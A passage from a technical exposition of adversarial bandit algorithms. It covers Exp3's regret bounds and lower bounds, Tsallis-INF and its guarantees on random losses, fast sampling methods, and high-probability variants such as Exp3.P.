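
Taking expectations works only for an action $k$ fixed before any draw. If $k$ is the action that turns out best in a particular run, the expected value of its estimated total loss need not equal that of its true total loss. The result therefore bounds the pseudo-regret against every adversary, and the expected regret when the adversary is oblivious. The bound holds on average over runs, and the regret in a single run can be much larger because the estimated totals are so noisy.

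A learner who does not know the horizon $T$ can use the rate $\eta_t=\sqrt{\ln K/(tK)}$ and recompute all the weights from the estimated total losses in each round. The telescoping argument for decreasing rates then gives a regret bound of $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times the bound for a known horizon.

### What the missing losses cost

For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, Exp3's bound is about 2,146, while the full-information bound is about 339. The ratio is $2\sqrt K$, or about 6.3 for ten actions. The factor $\sqrt K$ comes from the second moment of the loss estimates, which can reach $K$, while that of the true losses is at most 1. The factor 2 comes from the new inequality, which has $\eta^2/2$ where Hoeffding's lemma has $\eta^2/8$.

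The difference is larger when counted in rounds. With ten actions, guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 per round takes about 11,500 rounds under full information and about 460,000 with Exp3, which is 4K times as many. For fewer than $2K\ln K$ rounds, Exp3's bound exceeds T and guarantees nothing. This threshold is about 46 rounds for ten actions and 13,800 for a thousand.

The best learning rate is also lower by the factor $2\sqrt K$, which slows learning even on easy losses. In the earlier example, where one action always loses 0 and the other always loses 1, the forecaster with its fixed rate of 0.0235 had a regret of about 30 over 10,000 rounds. Exp3's estimate of the bad action's total loss grows by 1 per round on average, as the true total does, but its η is only 0.0083, so its regret is about 83, higher by the same factor of $2\sqrt K \approx 2.8$.

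Much of this extra regret comes from seeing fewer losses. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a game in which the learner may ask to see all K losses, but in at most $m$ of the T rounds. The minimax pseudo-regret is then of order $T\sqrt{\ln K/m}$. With $m=T/K$, the learner sees T losses in total, as many as in the bandit game, and the minimax pseudo-regret is of order $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$, which matches Exp3's bound.

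Some games fall between full-information and bandit feedback. Mannor and Shamir (2011) let each draw also reveal the losses of some related actions. For example, a user who clicks on one advertisement would probably have clicked on similar ones. The learner divides each observed loss by the total probability of drawing an action that reveals it. The regret is of order $\sqrt{\alpha T}$, up to logarithmic factors, where α is the size of the largest set of actions none of which reveals another. If ten advertisements fall into three groups, and showing one reveals the losses of its whole group, then α is 3 instead of 10.

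### Rewards, and why the 2002 version explores at random

Auer and colleagues presented Exp3 for rewards and with an extra ingredient. The learner draws uniformly at random with a small probability γ and follows the weights otherwise, so that

$$p_t(i)=(1-\gamma)\frac{w_t(i)}{W_t}+\frac\gamma K.$$

If the drawn action earns a reward $x$, the learner multiplies its weight by $e^{(\gamma/K)\,x/p_t(I_t)}$, so the learning rate is γ/K. Let $G_{\max}$ be the total reward of the best action. For every assignment of rewards, the regret is at most

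$$(e-1)\gamma G_{\max}+\frac{K\ln K}{\gamma}.$$

Tuning γ to any number $g$ that is at least $G_{\max}$ gives a regret bound of $2.63\sqrt{gK\ln K}$. No action can earn more than 1 per round, so a learner that knows $T$ can always use $g=T$. With this choice, ten actions and 100,000 rounds, γ is about 0.0116, so the learner picks an action uniformly at random in roughly 1,160 rounds. The regret bound is about 4,000, nearly twice the bound for the loss form.

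Auer and colleagues explain that without the uniform draws the learner might miss an action whose rewards are low at first and high later. Suppose action 1 gives a reward of 0.5 per round for 5,000 rounds and then nothing, while action 2 gives nothing for 5,000 rounds and then 1 per round. If the reward version runs without exploration at η = 0.0083, then by the halfway point action 1 has an estimated total reward of about 2,500 and action 2 has 0, so the learner draws action 2 about once in a billion rounds. Action 1 gives no reward from then on, so drawing it leaves the weights unchanged. The learner almost certainly finishes with a total reward of about 2,400, while always choosing action 2 would give 5,000.

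The loss version handles the same game without added exploration. With each loss set to 1 minus the reward, its expected regret is at most 167. While the learner keeps drawing action 1, that action's estimated loss grows and action 2's doesn't change, so the probability of drawing action 2 rises until the learner tries it again.

The loss and reward versions both record 0 for an action the learner did not draw, but a loss of 0 is the best possible result and a reward of 0 is the worst. Under full information, adding the same constant to every loss does not change the probabilities, because it multiplies all the weights by the same factor. Under bandit feedback, the constant affects only the drawn action's estimate, so it does change the probabilities. The learner can subtract any constant $v$ from the observed loss, divide by the drawn action's probability, and add $v$ back to every action's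 estimate, and the estimates still have the right means. Setting $v=0$ gives the loss version, and $v=1$ gives the reward version without its uniform draws.

The proofs differ in the sign of the exponent. Rewards enter as $e^x$ with positive $x$, and $e^x$ eventually outgrows every quadratic. Auer and colleagues use the bound $e^x\le1+x+(e-2)x^2$, which holds only for $x\le1$. The uniform draws keep the exponent at most 1 by giving every action probability at least γ/K. Losses enter as $e^{-x}$, whose exponent is never positive, so the quadratic bound holds however large the estimate is. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi credit Stoltz (2005) with observing that the mixing is unnecessary.

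The reward version has the advantage that its bound shrinks when even the best action earns little, because its error term contains the total rewards of all K actions and none of these exceeds $G_{\max}$. In the loss version, the corresponding term contains the total losses of all K actions, which are at least as large as the best action's loss, so the same step does not give a bound that shrinks when the best action loses little.

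### The slower rate of 1995

The conference version, *Gambling in a rigged casino*, proved a weaker regret bound for almost the same algorithm, of order $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{TK\ln K}$. Including its constant of $3/\sqrt[3]{2}$, the weaker bound is about 14,600 for ten actions and 100,000 rounds.

The 1995 algorithm uses Hedge as a subroutine. Hedge needs a reward between 0 and 1 for every action, but an estimated reward can be as large as K/γ, so the learner first multiplies each estimate by γ/K. The proof then applies Hedge's general guarantee, which allows for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. If Hedge runs at rate α on the rescaled rewards, the rate on the original scale is about $\eta=\alpha\gamma/K$, and the error term is about $\eta KG_{\max}/(2\gamma)$. The 2002 proof uses the second moment of the estimates instead, and its error term is $(e-2)\eta KG_{\max}$,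 without the division by γ. Using Hoeffding's lemma in the loss version weakens the bound in the same way. To offset the division by γ, the 1995 tuning sets γ to about 0.049 in this example, four times the 2002 value.

### Exp3.1: learning without a bound on the best reward

The 2002 bound requires a number $g$ at least as large as the best action's total reward. A learner that does not know the horizon $T$ cannot safely choose $g$, and if the rewards are small, setting $g=T$ makes the bound needlessly loose. Auer and colleagues remove the requirement with Exp3.1, which guesses $g$ and raises the guess when necessary.

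Exp3.1 works in epochs $r=0,1,2,\dots$ with the guesses $g_r=4^rK\ln K/(e-1)$. The tuning formula then gives $\gamma_r=2^{-r}$, so the learner explores in every round of the first epoch and halves its exploration rate with each new epoch. Each epoch restarts Exp3 with equal weights, but the learner keeps a separate estimate of each action's total reward since round 1. The epoch ends once the largest of these estimates exceeds $g_r-K/\gamma_r$. A single round can add at most $K/\gamma_r$ to an estimate, so no estimate exceeds $g_r$ before the epoch ends.

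Each guess is four times the previous one, so the regret bounds of successive epochs double and the last one dominates the sum. For every T, the regret is at most

$$10.5\sqrt{G_{\max}K\ln K}+13.8K+2K\ln K.$$

The main constant in Exp3.1's regret bound is four times that of Exp3 with a known $g$. Exp3.1 therefore has a better guarantee than Exp3 with $g=T$ only if the best action's total reward is less than about $T/16$. If the best action earns 1 in every round, Exp3.1's bound for ten actions and 100,000 rounds is about 16,100.

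### Running time

Computing all K probabilities every round takes time proportional to K. With a fixed learning rate this is unnecessary, because only one weight changes per round. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (Sato and Ito, 2025) stores the weights at the leaves of a binary tree in which every other node holds the sum of its two children. To draw an action, the learner starts at the root and picks a random number between 0 and the total weight. At each node, it goes left if the number is smaller than the left child's sum, and otherwise subtracts that sum and goes right. After updating the drawn action's weight, it recomputes the sums on the path back to the root. Each pass down or up the tree takes about $\log_2K$ steps, or twenty for a million actions. The probabilities are exactly those of Exp3, so the regret bound does not change.

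Another method reduces the expected time per round to a constant independent of K. Every K rounds, the learner stores the current weights in an alias table, which has K bins of equal size, each holding the weight of at most two actions. The learner draws an action by picking a bin at random and then choosing between the actions in it. Because weights fall after the table is built, the learner accepts the drawn action with probability equal to its current weight divided by its weight in the table, and otherwise draws again. The accepted actions then have exactly the right probabilities. The method relies on the loss version, in which weights never rise.

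Rejections are rare enough because the total weight falls slowly. The drawn action's weight drops from $w$ to $we^{-\eta\ell/p}$, which is at least $w-\eta\ell w/p$. Since $w/p$ is the total weight, the total falls by at most a fraction $\eta$ per round, however small $p$ is. If $T\ge2K\ln K$, the condition for the regret bound to be nontrivial, then $\eta K\le1$ and the total keeps at least a fraction $e^{-2}$ of its value over $K$ rounds. The learner therefore needs at most $e^2$ (about 7.4) attempts per round on average. Building a new table takes time proportional to $K$, but the learner can spread the work over many rounds by preparing one table while it uses another.

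An unknown horizon complicates this, because lowering the rate every round changes all K weights each time. Sato and Ito lower the rate only once every K rounds, when the learner rebuilds the table anyway. Their regret bound is $2\sqrt{TK\ln K}+K\sqrt{\ln K}$. For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, this is about 3,050, compared with 3,035 when the rate falls every round and about 7,330 with the doubling trick. An earlier fast method by Chewi and colleagues (2022) needed time of order $\log^2K$ per round and had a bound of $4\sqrt{TK\ln K}$.

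If the actions form a continuum, such as all prices between 0 and 1, the learner cannot store a weight for each one. *Efficient Online Proportional Sampling with Applications to Smoothed Online Learning* (Mirfakhar, Balcan and Beyhaghi, 2026) treats actions described by $d$ numbers, with rewards that are constant or linear within regions but jump at the boundaries. For example, a seller's revenue rises with the price until the buyer refuses, then drops. New boundaries arrive in every round, and after $t$ rounds they can cut the space into about $t^d$ regions with different weights. The paper's data structure draws an action with exactly the right probabilities in time of order $d\,t^{(d+1)/2}$, which for three dimensions is $t^2$ instead of $t^3$. This requires that the adversary choose only a spread-out distribution from which the boundaries are drawn, not their exact positions. If the boundaries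 also arrive in random order, the time falls to order $d(\log t)^{d+1}$.

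## The lower bound for bandits and the extra logarithm in Exp3

Under bandit feedback, no learner can guarantee regret of smaller order than $\sqrt{KT}$. Auer and colleagues proved in 2002 that for any number of actions $K\ge2$, any horizon T and any learner, some table of losses makes the expected regret at least

$$\frac1{20}\min\big(\sqrt{KT},\,T\big).$$

Exp3's bound of $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ is larger than the lower bound by a factor of a constant times $\sqrt{\ln K}$. Auer and colleagues left this gap as an open problem, and it took seven years to close.

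### Hiding one good action

The adversary tosses a separate coin for each action in each round to decide whether the action loses 1 or 0. All the coins are fair except that of one hidden action $i$, which loses with probability $1/2-\varepsilon$. Whenever the learner draws any other action, it loses ε more on average than the hidden action does. If $N_i$ is the number of times the learner draws action $i$, its regret against $i$ is therefore

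$$\varepsilon\,\big(T-\mathbb{E}_i[N_i]\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ is the average over games in which $i$ is the hidden action. The proof shows that $\mathbb{E}_i[N_i]$ cannot be close to T.

1. Compare this game with one in which every coin is fair, and write $\mathbb{E}_0$ for averages there. The learner makes T draws in total, so some action has $\mathbb{E}_0[N_i]\le T/K$. The adversary knows the learner's program and hides that action.
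2. The two games differ only in the coin of action $i$, so the learner learns which game it is in only by drawing $i$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between a fair coin and the hidden action's coin is $-\frac12\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)$, or about $2\varepsilon^2$. Each draw of $i$ adds this amount to the divergence between the learner's observations in the two games, and other draws add nothing. The total $D$ is therefore at most $-\frac{T}{2K}\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)$.
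3. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two games by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. Since $N_i$ lies between 0 and T, its average differs by at most $T\sqrt{D/2}$.

Putting these together, the regret is at least

$$\varepsilon\left(T-\frac TK-\frac T2\sqrt{-\frac TK\ln(1-4\varepsilon^2)}\right).$$

For small ε this is about $\varepsilon T\big(1-\frac1K-\varepsilon\sqrt{T/K}\big)$. If ε is much smaller than $\sqrt{K/T}$, missing the good action adds little regret, and if it is much larger, the learner has time to find that action and the bound becomes useless. Auer and colleagues choose $\varepsilon=\frac14\sqrt{K/T}$, or 1/4 if T is less than K. Even for two actions, the expression is then at least $0.057\sqrt{KT}$ (or $0.057\,T$ if T is less than K), which gives the constant 1/20. They choose the good action at random, so that the same random table is bad for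 every learner, and get the same expression.

For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, ε is 0.0025. In the fair game, some action gets at most 10,000 draws on average, so $D$ is at most about 0.125, and the probability of any event differs by at most 0.25 between the fair game and the game where that action is the good one. In the second game, the learner therefore draws the good action at most 35,000 times on average. It loses ε on average in each of the other 65,000 or more rounds, so its regret is at least 162. Exp3's upper bound is 2,146.

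The lower bound also shows that having many actions increases regret much more under bandit feedback than under full information, where regret grows with $\sqrt{\ln K}$. With a million actions, an adversary can force a regret of T/20 for any T up to a million.

Some loss patterns that make the full-information game easy do not help under bandit feedback. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore (2016), in *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, proved that the worst-case regret does not improve when one action is the best in every round, and that it cannot scale with the spread of the losses within a round. If all actions share a random baseline loss in each round and the hidden action's loss is always lower by ε, a learner with full information identifies the hidden action after one round. A bandit learner sees only the loss of the action it chose, so the variation in the baseline obscures the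 difference of ε.

### Logarithmic regret for random losses

Statisticians had known since 1985 that much smaller regret is possible when each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Lai and Robbins proved that the regret can then grow like $\ln T$. A common method is the upper confidence bound algorithm, UCB. In its version for losses, the learner takes each action's average observed loss, subtracts a margin that shrinks as it draws the action more often, and draws the action with the lowest result. If action $i$'s mean loss exceeds the best action's by a gap $g_i$, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi bound the pseudo-regret by

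$$\sum_{i:\,g_i>0}\Big(\frac{2a}{g_i}\ln T+\frac{a}{a-2}\Big),$$

where $a>2$ is a parameter that sets the width of the margin.

This result is consistent with the lower bound because Lai and Robbins fix the distributions and let T grow, whereas in the lower bound T is fixed first and the adversary then picks a gap of about $\frac14\sqrt{K/T}$, which is too small to detect in T rounds. With that gap, the logarithmic bound is of order $\sqrt{KT}\ln T$, which is larger than the lower bound. In the example with ten actions, a learner that kept playing against the same coins for 100 million rounds would find the good action, and its regret would then grow only logarithmically. But an adversary that knew the game would last 100 million rounds would have used a gap of about 0.00008 instead of 0.0025.

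### Exp3 at its usual learning rate

At the usual learning rate, the logarithm in Exp3's bound comes from the algorithm and not just from the proof. Let action 1 lose 0 in every round and every other action lose 1. The total weight starts at K, and action 1's weight stays at 1. Each loss lowers the total weight by at most a fraction η, the fact that made the fast sampling method work. Exp3 must therefore suffer at least about $\ln K/\eta$ losses before the total weight gets close to 1 and it settles on action 1. With $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln K/(TK)}$ and a long enough game, the regret is at least about

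$$\sqrt{\tfrac12KT\ln K},$$

which is half of the upper bound. For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, that is about 1,070.

The calculation covers only the usual rate. A larger η reduces the regret on this table but raises the other term of Exp3's bound, $\eta TK/2$. This example does not show whether some larger rate would keep the regret at order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every table.

### Replacing the entropy

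Jean-Yves Audibert and Sébastien Bubeck removed the logarithm in 2009 with an algorithm called INF, for "implicitly normalised forecaster". The later explanation in terms of entropy is simpler. Exp3 is follow-the-regularised-leader on the estimated losses, so its probabilities minimise

$$\sum_i p(i)\tilde L(i)+\frac1\eta\Phi(p),$$

where $\tilde L(i)$ is the estimated total loss of action $i$, and the penalty Φ is the negative Shannon entropy, $\sum_ip(i)\ln p(i)$. INF corresponds to a different Φ.

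For the penalties considered here, which add up a function $\phi$ of each probability, the pseudo-regret is at most

$$\frac{\text{range of }\Phi}{\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb{E}\sum_i\frac{\tilde\ell_t(i)^2}{\phi''(p_t(i))}.$$

The range is the difference between the penalty when one action has all the probability and the penalty when all actions have equal probability. The second derivative $\phi''$ measures how strongly the penalty resists a change in an action's probability, so a larger $\phi''$ means that a noisy estimate moves the probability less. *A Blackbox Approach to Best of Both Worlds in Bandits and Beyond* (2023) derives the second term for both of the entropies compared below.

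For the Shannon penalty, $1/\phi''(p)=p$, which gives the sum $\sum_i p_t(i)\tilde\ell_t(i)^2$ from Exp3's proof. The average of this sum over the draw is at most $K$, and the penalty's range is $\ln K$. Tuning $\eta$ gives a bound proportional to the square root of the product of these two quantities, which works out to $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$.

Now let the penalty be $-4\sum_i\sqrt{p(i)}$. Up to a constant factor and an added constant, this is a negative Tsallis entropy, one of a family that the physicist Constantino Tsallis introduced in 1988. Its second derivative is $p^{-3/2}$, so the sum becomes $\sum_ip_t(i)^{3/2}\tilde\ell_t(i)^2$. The estimate's mean square is still $\ell_t(i)^2/p_t(i)$, so the average over the draw is

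$$\sum_i\sqrt{p_t(i)}\,\ell_t(i)^2\ \le\ \sum_i\sqrt{p_t(i)}\ \le\ \sqrt K.$$

The range of the penalty is $4(\sqrt K-1)$, which is larger than $\ln K$, but the second term is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt K$, and the product of the two no longer contains a logarithm.

| Penalty | Range | Mean of the second-moment sum | Regret bound after tuning η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, $\sum_ip(i)\ln p(i)$ | $\ln K$ | at most $K$ | $\sqrt{2KT\ln K}$ |
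| Tsallis, $-4\sum_i\sqrt{p(i)}$ | $4(\sqrt K-1)$ | at most $\sqrt K$ | $2\sqrt{2KT}$ |

If we replace the square root with a general power α between 0 and 1 and scale the penalty by $1/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, the range is at most $K^{1-\alpha}/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$ and the second-moment sum is at most $K^\alpha$ on average. The product of these bounds is $K/(\alpha(1-\alpha))$, which is smallest at α = 1/2. As α approaches 1, the Tsallis penalty becomes the Shannon penalty and the logarithm reappears. *Improved Regret Bounds for Bandits with Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Eldowa and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof along these lines for a pool of experts.

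*Fighting Bandits with a New Kind of Smoothness* (2015) replaces the Shannon entropy with the Tsallis entropy in this way and quotes the same bound of $2\sqrt{2KT}$ for a polynomial form of INF. This bound is smaller than Exp3's only when there are at least 55 actions.

The new penalty also changes how quickly the learner abandons an action. Exp3's probabilities are proportional to $e^{-\eta\tilde L(i)}$. With the Tsallis penalty they are

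$$p(i)=\frac{4}{\eta^2\,(\tilde L(i)-x)^2},$$

where the number $x$ makes them sum to 1. The learner has no formula for $x$ but can find it in a few steps of Newton's method. The probability of a trailing action therefore falls with the square of its lag instead of exponentially. Suppose there are two actions, and after 10,000 rounds one trails by an estimated 2,000. Exp3 with its decreasing rate draws the trailing action with probability 0.000008, and the Tsallis rule with the rate $2/\sqrt t$ draws it with probability 0.0023.

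### Tsallis-INF

Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, analysed this rule with the decreasing rate $\eta_t=2/\sqrt t$, which needs no knowledge of T, and proved a pseudo-regret of at most $4\sqrt{KT}+1$ against any adversary. They halve the main term by using a less noisy estimate, which comes from Zimmert and Lattimore. The learner subtracts a constant from the observed loss and adds it back afterwards, as in the comparison of Exp3's loss and reward versions, and here the constant is 1/2. The squared quantity in the numerator is then at most 1/4 instead of 1. The learner skips the subtraction for actions with very small probabilities, where it could make the estimates too negative. With this change and the rate $4/\sqrt t$, the bound is

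$$2\sqrt{KT}+10K\ln T+16.$$

For ten actions and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 3,170, slightly more than Exp3's 3,035 when T is unknown. For 1,000 actions and ten million rounds, it is about 361,000, compared with 526,000 for Exp3. The published proof gives $14K\ln T$ rather than $10K\ln T$, which would raise the two figures to about 3,630 and 426,000. When T is known, Zimmert and Lattimore's leading term is $\sqrt{2KT}$, which is Exp3's bound without the logarithm.

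### The same algorithm when losses are random

Tsallis-INF also has logarithmic regret when the losses are random, and it can be run without knowing in advance whether they are random or adversarial. Its regret is logarithmic because its second-moment sum shrinks as the learner puts more of its probability on one action. Exp3's proof bounds the corresponding sum by K no matter how the probabilities are spread.

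Suppose action $i^*$ has the lowest mean loss, and every other action $i$ has a mean that is higher by $g_i>0$. The pseudo-regret is then exactly

$$\overline R_T=\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_{i\ne i^*}g_i\,\mathbb{E}[p_t(i)].$$

Apart from smaller terms, the adversarial analysis gives a second relation, for some constant $c$:

$$\overline R_T\ \le\ \sum_{t=1}^T\frac c{\sqrt t}\sum_{i\ne i^*}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[p_t(i)]}.$$

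Doubling the inequality and subtracting the equation leaves $\overline R_T$ on the left. On the right, each action contributes $2c\sqrt{z/t}-g_iz$ in round $t$, where $z$ is its expected probability. This is at most $c^2/(g_it)$ for every $z$. Since $\sum_t1/t$ is about $\ln T$, the regret is at most of order $\sum_i\ln T/g_i$. Zimmert and Seldin call this the self-bounding property of regret.

In full, their bound for the basic estimates is

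$$\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac{4\ln T+12}{g_i}+4\ln T+\frac1{g_{\min}}+\sqrt K+8,$$

where $g_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With ten actions and gaps of 0.1, this is about 7,000 after ten million rounds, when the adversarial bound is 40,000. After 100,000 rounds, however, the adversarial bound is the smaller of the two. The less noisy estimates reduce the coefficient of $\ln T/g_i$ from 4 to 1. When the gaps are small and the mean losses are near 1/2, that is within a factor of 2 of the best possible for any algorithm. Orabona proves both guarantees in textbook form with much larger constants, 32 in the adversarial bound and 256 in the random one.

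The power 1/2 is special here too. To get regret of order $\ln T/g_i$, the learner should draw action $i$ with probability of about $1/(g_i^2t)$ in round $t$. Drawing it more often adds too much regret, and drawing it less often risks mistaking a worse action for the best one. With the rate $2/\sqrt t$ and a lag of about $g_it$, the formula for $p(i)$ gives this probability. For any other power, the learner would have to adjust each action's penalty to its unknown gap. Earlier algorithms of this type had extra logarithmic factors in their regret bounds. For example, Exp3++, which adds random exploration to Exp3 to estimate the gaps, has a bound of order $\sum_i(\ln T)^2/g_i$ on random losses.

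The proof does not require independent draws. The mean losses may change from round to round, even in response to the learner's past actions, as long as the gaps between them stay fixed. If an adversary also alters the losses by a total of $C$, the regret is of order $S+\sqrt{SC}$, where $S=\sum_i\ln T/g_i$.

Fixed gaps with shifting means arise in duelling bandits, where the learner picks two actions in each round and sees only which one wins. If two copies of Tsallis-INF each choose one of the actions, each copy's choice shifts the other's chances of winning by the same amount for every action, so the gaps don't change. The pair therefore has logarithmic regret when the actions' qualities are fixed.

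### Experiments

Zimmert and Seldin compared their algorithm with UCB1 (a standard form of UCB), Exp3, Exp3++, Thompson sampling and Broad, which uses a logarithmic penalty. Each run lasted ten million rounds, and they repeated it 100 times. Thompson sampling draws each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the observations so far.

The first experiment used random losses with fixed means near 1/2 and varied the number of actions and the gap. Thompson sampling had the lowest regret, followed closely by Tsallis-INF with the less noisy estimates, and then by the basic version of Tsallis-INF. UCB1, Exp3 and Exp3++ had similar regret to one another, noticeably higher than the first three. Broad did far worse because of its large constants.

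In the second experiment, the best action's mean loss alternated between 0 and $1-g$, while the other actions' means alternated between $g$ and 1. The gap was always $g$, but each phase was 1.6 times as long as the one before. UCB1 and Thompson sampling had almost linear regret, whereas the shifts hardly affected the other algorithms. UCB1 compares averages over each action's own draws, so a worse action can look better if the learner drew it mostly in low-loss phases. These results show that an algorithm can perform well on random losses and still fail under quite mild changes, and that Tsallis-INF avoids this failure while performing only slightly worse on random losses.

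### Several best actions, and later extensions

The proof for random losses needs a unique best action. The best action has no gap, so the subtraction cannot cancel its term in the bound. Zimmert and Seldin remove that term by noting that the estimate for an action has almost no noise if the learner draws that action almost every time, but this works for only one action. They suspected that the uniqueness assumption was unnecessary because, in a simulation with one bad action and several equally good ones, the regret fell as they added good actions. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Guarantees for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) proved bounds that allow several best actions, for Tsallis penalties of any power between 0 and 1 and for the Shannon penalty. In *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits*, Pogodin and Lattimore (2019) modified INF so that its regret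 is small when the best action loses little and still has the optimal order in the worst case.

*Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to a harder form of feedback, in which the learner makes a series of decisions in each episode and sees only the episode's total loss. With a Tsallis penalty, the regret on adversarial losses is of order $\sqrt T$ in the number of episodes T. The analysis again uses sums of square roots of probabilities, and these sums shrink as the learner settles on the best choices.

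Another line of work avoids solving for the probabilities by subtracting random noise from each estimated total and drawing the action with the smallest result, much as Hannan did in 1957. With heavy-tailed Pareto noise, the probability of a trailing action falls polynomially, as in Tsallis-INF, and earlier work showed that this approach handles both random and adversarial losses in ordinary bandits. The loss estimate requires the inverse of the drawn action's probability, which the learner can estimate by redrawing the noise until the same action comes up again and counting the attempts. *Nearly Linear-Time Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader for Weakly Observable Graph Bandits* (Lee and Yoo, 2026) extends the method to games in which the learner can observe some actions' losses only by drawing other actions. Its algorithm matches the $T^{2/3}$ growth of the minimax regret in these games on adversarial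 losses and has logarithmic regret on random ones, with computing time of order $K\ln K$ per round.

These double guarantees apply to the pseudo-regret. Auer and Chiang proved in 2016 that an algorithm with the optimal pseudo-regret on random losses cannot also have the optimal expected regret against adaptive adversaries.

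## Average regret and the regret of a single run

Exp3's regret bound of $\sqrt{2TK\ln K}$ applies to the average regret over the learner's random draws. A learner usually plays only once, and a few runs can have very high regret even when the average is low. On some loss tables, plain Exp3 has a regret of at least $T/4$ with a probability that does not shrink as the game gets longer. Two modified algorithms, Exp3.P and Exp3-IX, keep the regret of order $\sqrt T$ in nearly every run by adding a small bias to the loss estimates.

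### How badly Exp3 can do

The variance of an importance-weighted estimate can be close to $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing the action. In Auer and colleagues' version, uniform draws keep every probability at or above γ/K. Ignoring K, γ is of order $1/\sqrt T$, so one estimate can have a variance of order $\sqrt T$. Over T rounds the variances can add up to order $T^{3/2}$, and they warn that the regret might be as large as the square root of that, $T^{3/4}$. For T = 100,000, $T^{3/4}$ is about 5,600 and $\sqrt T$ is about 316.

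The loss version of Exp3 has no uniform draws and can do worse. *Bandit Algorithms*, by Lattimore and Szepesvári, gives a two-action example with a number α between 1/4 and 1/2.

| | Loss per round, first T/2 rounds | Loss per round, last T/2 rounds | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 0 | 1 | T/2 |
| Action 2 | α | 0 | αT/2 |

Action 2 is the better one, but it looks worse for the first half of the game. Each time the learner draws it during that half, its estimated total loss rises by $\alpha/p$, where $p$ is the probability of drawing it. This lowers $p$, so the next draw takes longer to come and adds more. Lattimore and Szepesvári choose $\alpha$ so that after a certain number of draws $p$ is exactly $1/(8T)$. These draws take at most $T/8$ rounds on average, so with probability at least 1/2 they take no more than $T/4$ rounds. At least $T/4$ rounds of the first half then remain,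 and the chance that the learner draws action 2 again in them is at least about 3%. The probability that both happen is therefore at least about 1 in 65.

That one extra draw adds $8\alpha T$, which is at least $2T$, to action 2's estimated total loss. In the second half, action 1's estimated total loss rises by about 1 per round and reaches only about $T/2$, so the learner almost certainly never returns to action 2. The learner therefore loses 1 in each of the last $T/2$ rounds, while action 2's total loss over all $T$ rounds is at most $T/4$.

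For example, suppose T = 10,000 and α = 0.29, so that the usual η is 0.0083, and $p$ has fallen to 1 in 20,000 by 1,000 rounds before halfway. Action 2's estimated total is then about 1,190. If the learner does not draw action 2 again before halfway, it switches to action 2 about 1,190 rounds into the second half and finishes with slightly negative regret. If it does draw action 2 before halfway, which happens with probability of about 5%, the estimated total jumps by 5,800 and the regret is at least 3,550. Exp3's bound on the average regret for this game is 167.

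This is consistent with the bound. A 1/65 chance of regret T/4 adds T/260 to the average regret. For large T, that exceeds the bound, so the remaining runs must have negative regret on average. If regret could not be negative, Markov's inequality would limit the probability of a regret of T/4 to order $1/\sqrt T$.

The problem can remain when another penalty replaces the entropy. Pogodin and Lattimore prove a similar result for a class of follow-the-regularised-leader algorithms with two actions and a fixed learning rate of order $1/\sqrt T$, including those with the Tsallis penalty, which removes the logarithm from the regret bound. The variance of the regret is then of order $T^2$, the largest order possible when losses lie between 0 and 1. The result requires that an action whose estimated total lags by an amount of order $T$ has a probability of order $1/T$ or less, because the learner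 then has a constant chance of avoiding it for $T/2$ rounds. Under the Tsallis penalty, the probability falls as the inverse square of the lag and just meets this condition. The logarithmic penalty gives a trailing action a higher probability, of order $1/\sqrt T$, and they suspect, but do not prove, that it is more stable. They also expect the result to hold for learning rates that change during the game.

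### Exp3.P: a bonus for rarely drawn actions

A high-probability bound limits the regret in all but a fraction δ of runs. Auer and colleagues obtained one with Exp3.P, which works with rewards. Let $x_t(i)$ be the reward of action $i$ and $\tilde x_t(i)$ its importance-weighted estimate. Exp3.P uses

$$u_t(i)=\tilde x_t(i)+\frac{\beta}{p_t(i)}$$

instead, multiplies each weight by $e^{\eta u_t(i)}$, and mixes in uniform draws with probability γ. Every action gets the bonus $\beta/p_t(i)$ in every round, whether or not the learner drew it. For K = 10, T = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, a good choice of β is 0.0026. An action with probability 1/2 then gains about 0.005 per round, and one with probability 0.002 gains 1.3, which is more than any real reward, so its weight soon recovers.

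The bonus makes the estimated total an upper confidence bound, meaning that it is unlikely to fall far below the true total. To see this, fix an action $i$ and follow

$$Z_t=\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{s\le t}\big(x_s(i)-u_s(i)\big)\Big),\qquad Z_0=1.$$

1. Let $a=\beta(x_t(i)-\tilde x_t(i))$. For β ≤ 1 this is at most 1, so $e^a\le1+a+a^2$. Given the past, $a$ has mean 0 and mean square at most $\beta^2/p_t(i)$, so the mean of $e^a$ is at most $1+\beta^2/p_t(i)$, and hence at most $e^{\beta^2/p_t(i)}$.
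2. The bonus multiplies $Z_t$ by $e^{-\beta^2/p_t(i)}$, which cancels this growth. Given the past, the mean of $Z_t$ is therefore at most $Z_{t-1}$. A process with this property is called a supermartingale, and it follows that the mean of $Z_T$ is at most 1.
3. By Markov's inequality, $Z_T$ exceeds K/δ with probability at most δ/K. Adding these probabilities over the K actions gives, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all actions at once,

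$$\sum_t x_t(i)\ \le\ \sum_t u_t(i)+\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

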